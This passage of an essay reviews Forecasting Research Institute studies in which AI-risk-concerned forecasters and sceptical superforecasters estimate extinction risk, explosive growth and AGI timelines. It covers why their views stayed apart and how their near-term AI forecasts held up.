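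An average can also hide large movements in opposite directions. The Institute asked both groups how likely it was that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, a less extreme version of the explosive growth Davidson had studied. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the highest forecast among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group. Participants within each group also disagreed about what such growth would imply about the risk from AI. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought an AI able to produce so much growth would have to be under reasonable control, while others saw such growth as evidence of a dangerously capable AI.

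The question of whether explosive growth would happen mattered more to the concerned group than any other, yet their median risk estimate would be 26% if it did, compared with 25% at the start of the project. An economist could therefore use a model to convince all of them that explosive growth was coming and hardly change that median, so someone who measured only the risk estimate would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to persuade them.

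Participants' answers also changed when they spent more time on a question. They first spent about ten minutes considering whether AI would kill people in two separate incidents, with more deaths in the second. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if that happened. When participants later spent about an hour on the same question, the concerned group's median was 17%, below their starting estimate. The first answers were evidently not settled beliefs, and answers in a study that gives people ten minutes with a model may be just as unstable.

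In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics spent 80 hours on the project, so haste is unlikely to explain why their views didn't move. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because at the end each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

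The missing argument matters because the sceptics reasoned the other way round, by multiplying the chances of the steps to extinction. One concerned participant called this "default-success" reasoning and his own side's "default-failure". Lifland had objected to Carlsmith's report on similar grounds, and the debate suggests that the two sides start from different chains of steps. Better estimates for the steps to extinction won't persuade someone who thinks survival is what needs explaining.

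Another reader of the summary wrote that if clever people with good forecasting records read an argument and still come nowhere near its author's view, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. His reason was that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. He said he would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1 or 2%. He also thought that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

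### The forecasts and later progress

The superforecasters earned their good records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, so their record on AI is a better test of that argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

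Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts had given probabilities of only 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI systems reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts had expected it in 2030, but a Google DeepMind system achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

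The superforecasters would therefore have forecast the pace of AI better if they had moved towards the experts' views. It is less clear that they should also have moved towards the experts on extinction risk. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics had said in advance that progress in coding and mathematics would hardly affect their risk estimates. They even gave AI a higher chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030 than the concerned group did (20% against 10%).

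That position is hard to reconcile with their other forecasts. One of the sceptics' main arguments was that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. Their median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. They also gave a 7.6% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable before 2100, and a further 12% chance that it would do so in the following century. If AI is advancing much faster than they assumed, some of that 12% should be moved to before 2100.

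Faster progress still wouldn't justify a jump to 20%. Suppose a sceptic reaches 0.1% by giving a 0.4% weight to a worldview in which the risk is 25%, and the rest to one in which it is zero. If recent progress was three times as likely under the first worldview as under the second, the first worldview's weight should rise to 1.2% and her estimate to 0.3%. To reach 10%, she would need evidence more than 160 times as likely under the first as under the second. Tripling her estimate would be sensible, but it would look like no movement in a table of group medians.

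The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters in this panel therefore expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do, so the two groups' 2022 disagreement about risk doesn't translate into a simple disagreement about dates.

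The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeated questions can show how a group's beliefs change without relying on volunteered accounts. But panelists follow the news between rounds, so to isolate the effect of an explicit model, the Institute would have to give one to a randomly chosen half of the panel and compare their answers with the rest.
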